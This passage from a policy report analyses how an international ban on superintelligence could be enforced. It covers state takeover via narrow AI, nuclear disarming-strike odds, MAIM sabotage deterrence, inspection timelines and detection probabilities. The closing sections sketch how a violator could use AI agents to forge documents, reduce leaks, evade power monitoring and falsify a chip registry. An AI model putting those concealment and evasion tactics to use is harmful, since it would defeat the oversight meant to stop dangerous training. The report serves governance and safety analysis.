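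Turchin thinks this would most likely begin in the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, and names the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government. Such a service has money, secret data, sensors and skilled staff, and its state already has nuclear weapons. It can also read everything open researchers publish without publishing anything itself.

The narrow AI could be a code breaker, a system that finds patterns in surveillance data, a planner like the game-playing program AlphaZero, or an engineering program that designs better weapons. Turchin expects a state would have to combine several of these. In his main example, a state uses planning and intelligence tools to find a way to win a nuclear war with little damage to itself. It might then not have to fight, because it could force its rivals to surrender and accept inspections. He adds that it might first have to demonstrate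 that it could disarm them.

It makes sense to require that the state know about its advantage. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which left the Americans less certain of their lead. Turchin contrasts this with British code breaking in the Second World War. The British could infer that Germany had no comparable ability, because if it had, it would have stopped using such codes itself. He therefore thinks a state has to achieve dominance in intelligence before any other kind.

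The AI Police would do much of what intelligence agencies do now, but with no gaps in coverage. Turchin wants monitoring instruments in every research center capable of dangerous work, and software that flags suspicious people. He cites New Orleans as a precedent, where police used Palantir software to pick out likely offenders from their social connections. The tool that wins control might not be able to police AI research afterward. A system that reads everyone's messages could do it, but Turchin says a victor who relied on a program for winning nuclear wars would have to invent something else quickly.

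He says that he doesn't recommend the plan, that there is nothing good about it, and that a peaceful committee under the United Nations would be much better. He warns that a state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. One that succeeded might become a corrupt global dictatorship, and it would more likely have acted out of nationalism than out of concern about superintelligence.

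Turchin makes another, less conspicuous concession that weakens his argument more. He borrows the researcher Kaj Sotala's distinction between a decisive strategic advantage, which is overwhelming, and a smaller, "major" one. He says that most of what he describes would give only a major advantage, which would make the takeover riskier and more violent. He also expects any advantage to last no more than a year, which is very little time to conquer the world and install monitors in its laboratories.

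### Could narrow AI disarm a nuclear power?

The plan depends on a credible disarming strike, meaning an attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. Nuclear powers guard against such a strike by hiding some of their weapons, mainly on submarines and mobile launchers. Britain relies entirely on submarines and always keeps at least one at sea.

An attacker has to get nearly all of them. If it destroys each weapon with probability q, and the outcomes are independent, then

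chance that none survive = q^N

where N is the number of separate targets. With 30 targets and a 99 percent chance against each, the attacker has a 74 percent chance of complete success. With 300 targets, that falls to 5 percent, and on average three survive. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 300, it would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent against each. These numbers are illustrative, and real failures wouldn't be independent, since one wrong assumption could spoil the whole attack.

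Planning software doesn't solve this. AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself under exact rules with the whole board in view. Nuclear war has no exact rules, the opponent hides its forces, and no two-sided nuclear war has ever happened to learn from. Turchin himself thinks a perfect model of the world is unlikely without general AI.

Better intelligence is a more serious possibility. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Narrow tools are good at sorting sensor data. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggesting that advanced AI might expose submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defense effective, but they don't test this claim.

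There are good reasons to doubt that AI will let a state find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, at least if the arsenal is large. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to overcome the physical obstacles soon and that defenders would respond with countermeasures. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist stresses that AI can also help a state deceive its enemy's sensors. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), at the research organization RAND, likewise describe a contest between hiding and finding that AI could reshape. The hider succeeds if even a few of its weapons survive, so it can tolerate many more failures than the finder.

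Missile defense would have to stop any missiles that survived. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, intended for a small attack such as one from North Korea. Software can improve tracking, but it can't supply the hundreds of additional interceptors needed. An opponent can also build more missiles or add decoys, often for less than the defender would spend to counter them.

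Even if narrow AI made a disarming strike possible, the attacker would have trouble knowing it, because no rehearsal can show whether the software has missed an enemy submarine. Turchin's plan depends on an advantage its owner can be sure of, and this one would be uncertain until it was used. The enemy might still believe the strike would work, and a state that fears losing its weapons may prepare to launch them sooner. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded in a 2018 RAND report that what adversaries believe about AI may matter as much for nuclear stability as what it can do.

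Nuclear superiority has also been a poor means of compelling other states to act. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. This suggests that a modest nuclear advantage wouldn't make other states accept inspectors. It doesn't refute Turchin, who has in mind a far greater superiority than any in that record.

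### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, propose a threat that doesn't depend on disarming anyone. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because either can retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

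The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers, and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, emphasize that these responses are preemptive rather than retaliatory. They recommend that states discuss their red lines, allow some verification, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals feel shut out.

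A MAIM threat could help enforce a ban, although it has a different red line. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a forbidden activity is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human involvement. The MIRI draft would stop development long before that.

Critics doubt that a state could tell when a rival is nearing superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's creators acknowledge, and the Modern War Institute questions the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. An enforcer may know a data center's size but not whether people or AIs are doing the research inside.

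Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI projects and that mutual pressure would lead to better verification over time. This is a plausible account of how inspections might begin, but it leaves open what a state should do if its rival crosses the line before they begin.

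The line is also unclear. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state can automate its research a little at a time, and no single step may seem worth a war. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that a full recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

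That example is less helpful than it looks, because an attacker that blacks out a country knows it has done something extreme, whereas a company that automates another tenth of its research may think it has done nothing unusual. A compute threshold is much easier to define. *Refining MAIM* recommends moving the red line earlier, to chip fabrication or concentrations of computing power, which would turn MAIM into something close to enforcing a ban. Some violations would still be hard to observe, since satellite detection becomes unreliable somewhere below 10,000 chips.

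Another objection concerns what the threat costs the target. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that stopping a program voluntarily costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage. A state might as well try its luck. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, a state that cares only about the program continues as long as

(1 − p) × V > C

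where V is the value of success and C the cost of trying. With V at 100 and C at 5, the saboteur has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat also forces a determined rival to spend heavily on protecting its project. In these terms, they expect C to rise. At a C of 30, a success rate just above 70 percent would be enough, provided the extra protection didn't also lower p.

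Sabotage may not reach even that rate. *Refining MAIM* reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and kept going more slowly. If a project loses one month in every three to sabotage, two years of work takes three. Espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes never halted development altogether in those games, though the sample was small. If sabotage only delays development, the enforcer has to threaten other things the state values, and the danger of war grows.

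The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage isn't credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds the condition that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in.

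Hendrycks and Khoja generally answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that both deterrence and a race risk escalation, but notes that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. It also expects deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will make projects harder to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only for some years of stability before states move to something more verifiable.

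Two proposals from RAND researchers rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the American AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of keeping it open to sabotage. A more resilient industry gives a rival less reason to attack, but it would also be harder to stop if it broke a ban.

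### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The nuclear cases are a useful test of coercion in general, because the coercing states were much stronger than their targets and still had very mixed results.

| Target | What happened | What limited the coercion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | Disarmed after 1991, invaded in 2003 | Information and assurance |
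| North Korea | Tested a weapon in 2006 | Willingness to risk war |
| Iran | Accepted limits in 2015, expanded its program after 2018, came under attack in 2025 and 2026 | Keeping a bargain, then information |

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by working in secret. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, UN inspectors found and dismantled far more of the nuclear program than bombing had destroyed. But Iraq had hidden so much that few believed its later denials, even though little remained by then. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, and American investigators later concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

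The United States never lacked the force to coerce Iraq, but it gave Iraq little reason to cooperate fully. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. In the terms used above, a was high. Better monitoring could have reduced the uncertainty about Iraq's weapons, but it could not have changed Albright's policy.

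The United States knew where North Korea's main reactor was and considered bombing it in 1994. It could have destroyed the building, but it feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul, near the border. The two countries made a deal that froze the reactor, but the deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Information did matter at the end, because a separate uranium program had been harder to see. But the main limit was the damage a war would do, which a better image classifier would not have reduced.

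Iran comes closest to a success. Under sanctions, it agreed in 2015 to limit uranium enrichment and admit inspectors, and the other parties lifted many sanctions in return. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The attack damaged the plants but left inspectors unable to verify the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which they later estimated at about 440 kilograms when the attack began. In February 2026 the two countries attacked again on a larger scale, which suggests that neither thought the first attack had been enough. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf came during that war.

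Libya's experience gives states reason to doubt assurances that they will be safe if they comply. The country gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry publicly concluded that disarming had left Libya open to attack.

These cases are only partly comparable to a ban on AI. A nuclear program takes years, which gives sanctions time to work, but 10,000 chips can exceed the MIRI draft's limit in three days. Sanctions can't stop a training run that short, though they can discourage a state from building up chips and staff for much larger ones. A holdout's AI program also depends on imports more than most nuclear programs did, because uranium is found in many countries while the machines for making advanced chips come from one company.

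### Weak holdouts and nuclear-armed ones

If Norvale's country has no nuclear weapons and imports its chips, a coalition can cut off those imports, freeze the government's assets and, in the worst case, strike the data centers. Specialized software and ordinary institutions are enough for all of this. The coalition may still fail because it lacks evidence that persuades its members, or because some of them keep trading with Norvale.

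Nuclear weapons make a country more dangerous to attack, but if it imports its chips, other countries can still refuse to sell to it. Russia and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, but neither can make the most advanced AI chips. A threat to withhold chips is also more credible than a threat to bomb, because the coalition can carry it out without starting a war. Smugglers will get some chips through, and a few hundred are enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit. By withholding chips, a coalition could hope to prevent very large projects, but probably not every small one.

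The hardest state to coerce is a nuclear power with a large economy that designs or makes its own chips. If China or the United States refused, sanctions would hurt both sides badly and a strike could lead to nuclear war. Scher and colleagues treat these two countries as essential to any agreement. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

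Narrow tools almost certainly can't force a state that refuses to comply with the ban to do so. Human institutions can't either, since they found no way to disarm a nuclear superpower against its will during the entire Cold War.

### A superhuman strategist

The argument for a general agent is most persuasive when a state refuses to comply. An AI much better at strategy than any person might find a weapon, a bribe or a political weakness that people had missed, and nobody can rule this out. Overpowering a nuclear state also takes planning across many fields at once, which narrow tools can't do.

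But an AI that can overpower China or the United States can presumably overpower its owner too. Yudkowsky says weakness can't make this kind of system safe, and the ban is meant to prevent it from being built.

The enforcer would also have to survive until the agent was ready. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. A rival that learned of the enforcer's project would have no reason to believe it was only for enforcement, and could attack before the project was finished. The enforcer could try to work in secret, but it would then be doing what it forbids everyone else to do.

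Under the looser reading of "narrow tools alone", a supervised general model could still help negotiators. It could compare thousands of sanctions packages, look for ways to let the target's leaders retreat without embarrassment, or play the opposing side in a war game. But it would not reduce the number of cities at risk if the negotiators misjudged the other side.

### A coalition that includes the strongest states

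If both the United States and China join the ban, no one has to coerce either into accepting it. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, some because they understand the danger and others in return for security or access to permitted AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan matter more than their military power suggests because of their places in the chip supply chain. If they joined too, a holdout would have few places to buy chips.

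MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such an agreement to a military alliance against a common enemy, in which rivals can cooperate at great expense without trusting or liking each other. Its examples include Athens and Sparta fighting Persia, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union fighting Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspending their civil war to fight Japan. It notes that the Second World War took more than 40 percent of American annual output at its peak.

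The essay distinguishes this from deterrence. It predicts that some governments or companies will want superintelligence so much that no threat will discourage them, so the coalition has to make building it impossible. The essay also distinguishes the plan from nuclear nonproliferation, in which a few states keep the weapon they deny to others. Under a ban, the superpowers give up superintelligence too. That should lower H, since a holdout would find it less humiliating to accept a rule that the strongest states also obey.

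The historical examples are less encouraging because many such coalitions formed only after an attack had made the threat obvious. Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance against Germany in the summer of 1939, and Churchill embraced the Soviet cause in June 1941 because Germany had just invaded. *The Coalition* concedes that superintelligence isn't clearly a threat to everyone yet and isn't an external enemy like a hostile state, but expresses hope that the danger will become clear in time. The allies had years to recover from their late start against Germany, and a coalition against superintelligence might not.

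Coalition members could also break the ban themselves, because the companies most able to build superintelligence are in the United States and China. Each government would still have to deter the other from cheating, and without using military force it could threaten to restart its own development if the other did. This threat is credible and needs no superhuman planning. But carrying it out would bring back the race that both joined the coalition to escape, so the threat is useful only while both governments fear that race more than they want to win it.

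## Whether the tasks can be joined without a general agent

Suppose the United States and China both keep the ban, and their coalition has a workable method for each of the four tasks. Somebody still has to follow up a missing serial number with a search, use the search to support an accusation, and act on the accusation to get a shutdown, while Norvale tries to obstruct every step. The best remaining argument for a general agent is about connecting these steps, and it combines three claims.

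The integration claim is that the evidence and decisions span so many fields that only a system with general abilities could combine them. The adaptation claim is that violators will learn to avoid any specialized tool, so the enforcer needs a system that can invent new methods. The speed claim is that a chain of analysts and committees will finish its work after the training run has ended.

### Bostrom's officers

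In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a civilization could do if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy cities. He imagines a far larger monitoring system, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby, and sends suspicious recordings to a monitoring station, where an officer watches them. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, and he doesn't say whether such a system would be worth having.

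He estimates that if monitoring one person cost $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 percent of output adjusted for local prices but about 1.2 percent at market exchange rates. The $140 is an assumption about how low falling prices for cameras, storage and computing might bring the cost.

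The cost also depends heavily on how often the software raises a false alarm. If an officer spends five minutes on each alarm and works eight hours a day, one false alarm per person per year would require about 220,000 officers on duty at the stations each day. One per person per day would require 80 million, and paying each of them about $13,000 a year would use the whole $1.1 trillion, leaving nothing for the tags.

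In this design, the officers handle most of the tasks that require general intelligence. The software sorts recordings into ordinary and suspicious, and a person works out what a suspicious one means and what to do about it. So a system can have billions of sensors and many possible responses without a central planner. But Bostrom assumes that the sorting works. Recognizing any preparation for mass destruction from gestures and conversation is a much broader task than recognizing a cooling tower, and an engineer would now probably build that filter on a general model. His sketch therefore supports the looser reading of "narrow tools alone" better than the strict one.

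An enforcer of an AI ban has an easier job because it can watch chips and buildings instead of everybody. If it also wanted to watch people, it could use the partial version that Bostrom mentions, in which only people on a list wear tags. With 100,000 researchers on the list and one false alarm per researcher per week, about 150 officers could review all the alarms. The MIRI draft is much less intrusive and relies on interviews and employment records.

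### Connecting the evidence

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research, including one group aimed at covert projects. More mechanisms give the enforcer more clues, but also more work connecting them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the whole system and what would trigger a response.

In Norvale's case, connecting the tasks might take little more than a shared database that uses the same labels for chips, companies and sites. The registry reports 1,200 missing chips. An investigator compares the reseller's deliveries with the buildings that the image and power tools have flagged, then orders the ownership records of the most likely sites. A lawyer checks whether the evidence meets the treaty's standard, and a duty officer sends the complaint.

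People sometimes fail to connect information they already have. American intelligence officers knew in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa, but they didn't put him on a watch list until August 2001, a few weeks before he helped hijack an airliner. Congress set up a center in 2004 to pool such information. But on Christmas Day 2009, a passenger carried a bomb onto a flight to Detroit, even though his father had warned an American embassy about him. A White House review concluded that the government had enough information to uncover the plot, but that its analysts had failed to connect it.

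Better information sharing would have helped with al-Mihdhar, but in 2009 the analysts already had access to the pieces and missed the link among a great many other reports. The 2009 case supports the integration claim and counts against the strict reading, since a general model that reads everything might have found the link. It would only have had to report the link, though, because the people receiving the report could already cancel a visa or search a passenger.

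### Four tasks in a row

Well-connected tasks can still fail one after another. If the enforcer completes each of the four tasks with a probability of 95 percent, its chance of stopping one violator is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81 percent

and its chance of stopping ten independent violators is 0.81 to the tenth power, or 13 percent. A general agent would face the same arithmetic. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all ten, it would need to succeed 99.87 percent of the time at each of the forty steps.

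The 13 percent figure is low mostly because the enforcer gets only one attempt at each task. If it gets a second, independent attempt whenever it fails, its success rate per task rises to 99.75 percent and its chance of stopping all ten violators rises to 90 percent. An inspector turned away by guards can return with the police, and an enforcer whose accusation fails to convince can try again with better evidence. But a second attempt takes time, so the enforcer's reliability depends on how long the violation lasts.

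Repeated attempts come most naturally in searching. If the enforcer has a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site each month, its chance over a year is

1 − 0.8¹² = 93 percent

This assumes the site stays in place for the year. Over the ten days of Norvale's training run, the same rate gives only 7 percent. But the enforcer has more than ten days to search, because it can start looking when the chips go missing and Norvale needs time to fit out the cold store before the run begins.

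The 93 percent figure also assumes that a site missed one month is just as likely to be found the next. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 40 percent monthly chance of discovery and the other half have none. The average in the first month is still 20 percent, but after a year the enforcer has found only half the sites. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found a similar pattern in simulated power readings from monitored data centers. Repeated checks caught at least 87 percent of the best-disguised training runs within a day but would never have flagged most of the rest.

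Using several methods to search for illicit training helps if each method has different blind spots. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* claims that its methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. MIRI wants the treaty that these methods would enforce, so somebody else should test that claim.

The number of violators isn't fixed either, because likely punishment discourages attempts. A would-be violator goes ahead if

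(1 − P) × V > P × F

where P is the chance that the enforcer stops and punishes it, V the value of success and F the penalty. With P at 81 percent, V at 100 and F at 50, the left side is 19 and the right side about 40, so the violator stays out. If eight of the ten reason like this, the enforcer has a 66 percent chance of stopping the two that remain. But a violator that values superintelligence at 1,000 still goes ahead, and it may well be the most capable of the ten. Bostrom adds that some people would accept any punishment. They are a greater danger with weapons that one person can build at home than with AI, as long as a training run takes hundreds of expensive chips.

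### How long governments take

A training run can be shorter than a diplomatic meeting. The table uses the same speed per chip as before, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and adds a run 100 times the size of the MIRI draft's limit. By Aguirre's estimate, that run would be about five times the size of GPT-4's.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
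| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Arms control gives some idea of how long inspection and a collective decision take. The first two rows below are treaty deadlines, and the others are what happened in practice.

| Case | From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Inspectors' arrival in the country | Access to the site | At most 4.5 days |
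| Nuclear test ban treaty, not yet in force | Request for an inspection | Inspectors' arrival | At most 6 days |
| Syria, 2013 | Sarin attack near Damascus | Security Council order to disarm | 37 days |
| North Korea, 1993 | Request for a special inspection | Finding of noncompliance | 51 days |
| Iran, 2002–2006 | Public exposure of the Natanz plant | First UN sanctions | 4 years and 4 months |

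No member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years, though the deadlines look encouraging. The Syrian case went quickly because UN inspectors were already in Damascus, the United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia agreed to a plan. In North Korea, inspectors never got into the sites they had asked to see.

The speed claim is therefore right about the legal limit, which a violator with 10,000 chips would cross before any of these procedures had finished. But crossing it doesn't produce a superintelligence. That violator would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which is longer than the procedures took for Syria or North Korea but much shorter than they took for Iran. With 100,000 chips it would need a month, so the enforcer would have to act while the data center was still under construction. Better algorithms will leave the enforcer even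 less time.

A faster analyst would have saved almost no time in Iran's case. Inspectors visited Natanz within about six months of its exposure, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's board did not find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005. Governments already had most of the facts and chose to delay. For much of that time, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran in the hope of avoiding such a finding.

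An enforcer could save far more time by letting inspections go ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspection must wait until the Executive Council approves it by consensus. Adopting the chemical weapons rule would end the wait for consensus and remove the American and Chinese vetoes, so presumably neither country would like it. If operators also had to switch off their chips when they received a complaint, a run at a cooperative site could stop the same day.

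A general agent could stop the run within minutes, but only if governments had authorized it to act before they had seen the evidence. They could give a human duty officer the same authority and lose perhaps an hour. A human would be too slow only in a contest inside a computer network, where the other side reacts in seconds.

### When violators learn

Norvale will study every case in which the enforcer catches a violator. If electricity records exposed the last one, Norvale will generate its own power. A state could do this on a large scale. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much. The enforcer then has to rely on other sources, such as spies, interviews and leaks. Scher and Thiergart think it could organize this work within a year.

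The enforcer can keep up when the violator has to move heavy objects, but will tend to fall behind when the violator only has to change documents or code. Norvale can change a false invoice in an afternoon. Moving 1,200 chips to another building with enough power takes weeks and gives more people a chance to notice, and the enforcer's engineers can probably collect new pictures and retrain an image classifier in less time than that.

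Adapting quickly also creates a security risk, because complex software that keeps accepting updates is easier to hack. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one commenter responded that engineers can make a system extremely hard to hack if it does one job, has little contact with the outside and runs code that nobody can modify. An enforcer could therefore keep the mechanisms that switch off chips simple and fixed, and update only the software that makes suggestions to people. A violator that corrupted the suggestions would mislead an analyst but wouldn't gain control of the shutdown mechanisms.

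The enforcer can also re-examine old evidence as its tools improve. The International Olympic Committee stores athletes' samples for years, and when it retested those from the 2008 and 2012 Games with better methods, it caught more than 100 athletes who had passed the first time. If the enforcer keeps its satellite images, trade records and hashes of data center traffic, Norvale has to disguise its work well enough to evade software that doesn't exist yet. Re-examining evidence can't stop a run that has already ended, but it may expose a project that is growing slowly, or worry an engineer who is deciding whether to join one.

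### A violator with its own agents

So far this report has assumed that the violator is an ordinary organization. But general agents already exist, and a violator has no reason to obey a rule against using them. In the hardest case, Norvale uses agents for research, concealment and defense while the enforcer has only specialized software and its staff.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That growth is more worrying than the level. The figure needs caution, because Anthropic was measuring its own product and used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest of the work went no faster, research would be about 35 percent faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The real gain could be larger, because the models also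 help with work they don't lead, or smaller, because the work they lead still takes time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside test with less favorable results. Agents were given research questions from unpublished papers. They did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and newer models may do better, but the test suggests that a hidden team would still need good researchers to judge which results to believe.

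Agents also need chips to run on, and a hidden team doesn't have many. If it gives a share r of its chips to the agents, and their discoveries make training e times as efficient, the team comes out ahead only if

e × (1 − r) > 1

With half its chips running agents, Norvale has to halve the computation its model needs to break even. If it matched the pace of the whole field, which cuts the computation needed by a factor of three each year, that would take about seven and a half months. A small team with 600 chips for all its experiments would probably need longer, unless somebody outside made the discovery and it leaked.

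A state could hide more than this. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that cooperating governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days if one project held them all and could make them work together. The group's plan for monitoring the chips that governments find also depends on technology that is one to two years away, so a state would have time to hide some of its chips.

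The agents may help Norvale more with secrecy than with research. If each person who knows the secret has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, replacing 90 out of 100 people with agents lowers the chance of a leak from 39 percent to 5 percent. Agents can also invent customers for the cold store, produce their invoices, delivery complaints and a website, and keep the stories consistent for months. An analyst who checks only documents might well believe them, but an inspector who goes inside will find servers instead of frozen fish.

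Narrow tools would probably lose to general agents in a contest over computer networks. General models have already taken over simulated company networks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, although those networks had no active defenders. Norvale's agents could use the same skills to keep the enforcer out of the cold store's network, or to break into the chip registry and mark the 1,200 missing chips as destroyed. The enforcer can make the registry much harder to falsify by having several governments keep separate copies, some of them offline.

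### Better models for the enforcer or fewer for the violator

One answer is to give the enforcer supervised general models, so that it can read as many kinds of material as Norvale's agents can forge. The enforcer would have plenty of chips for this. The AI Futures Project estimates that 2 percent of the chips governments could find would outnumber all the chips they couldn't find.

The enforcer's models might be worse than a violator's, however, because the enforcer would have to respect the MIRI draft's cap on further training and a violator wouldn't. Governments could make an exception for the enforcer, but they would then have a laboratory training better and better models to stop everyone else from doing so. Before governments make that exception, the enforcer should try to get more out of the old models with better data, better search tools and more analysts to check the results.

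The other answer is to control the models that already exist. Companies that rent out access to their models can check their customers' identities, keep records and refuse suspicious work. If Norvale can rent agents from an ordinary company, r in the formula above is zero and all 1,200 chips are free for training. Controls could force it to run agents on its own chips, which slows the training run, or to rent them under a false name, which leaves evidence. But every capable model published before the ban makes these controls less useful, because companies can't take back published weights. A state may also be able to steal the weights that companies keep secret.

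Controls are therefore more useful against a small company than against a state, and most useful if governments introduce them well before a ban. They would also be fairly cheap, since companies already keep customer records. An enforcer that could have only controls or supervised models should choose the supervised models, because they still help after a violator has obtained good agents.

An enforcer with supervised models would still be slower than Norvale's agents in a fight over a network, and could lose while waiting for a person to approve each move. If the host government cooperates, the enforcer doesn't need to win that fight, because the police can cut the power at the cold store while the agents are still defending its servers. If the government is protecting the project, a faster agent might get into the network, but the enforcer would then be attacking a state and would have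 to deal with that state's response.
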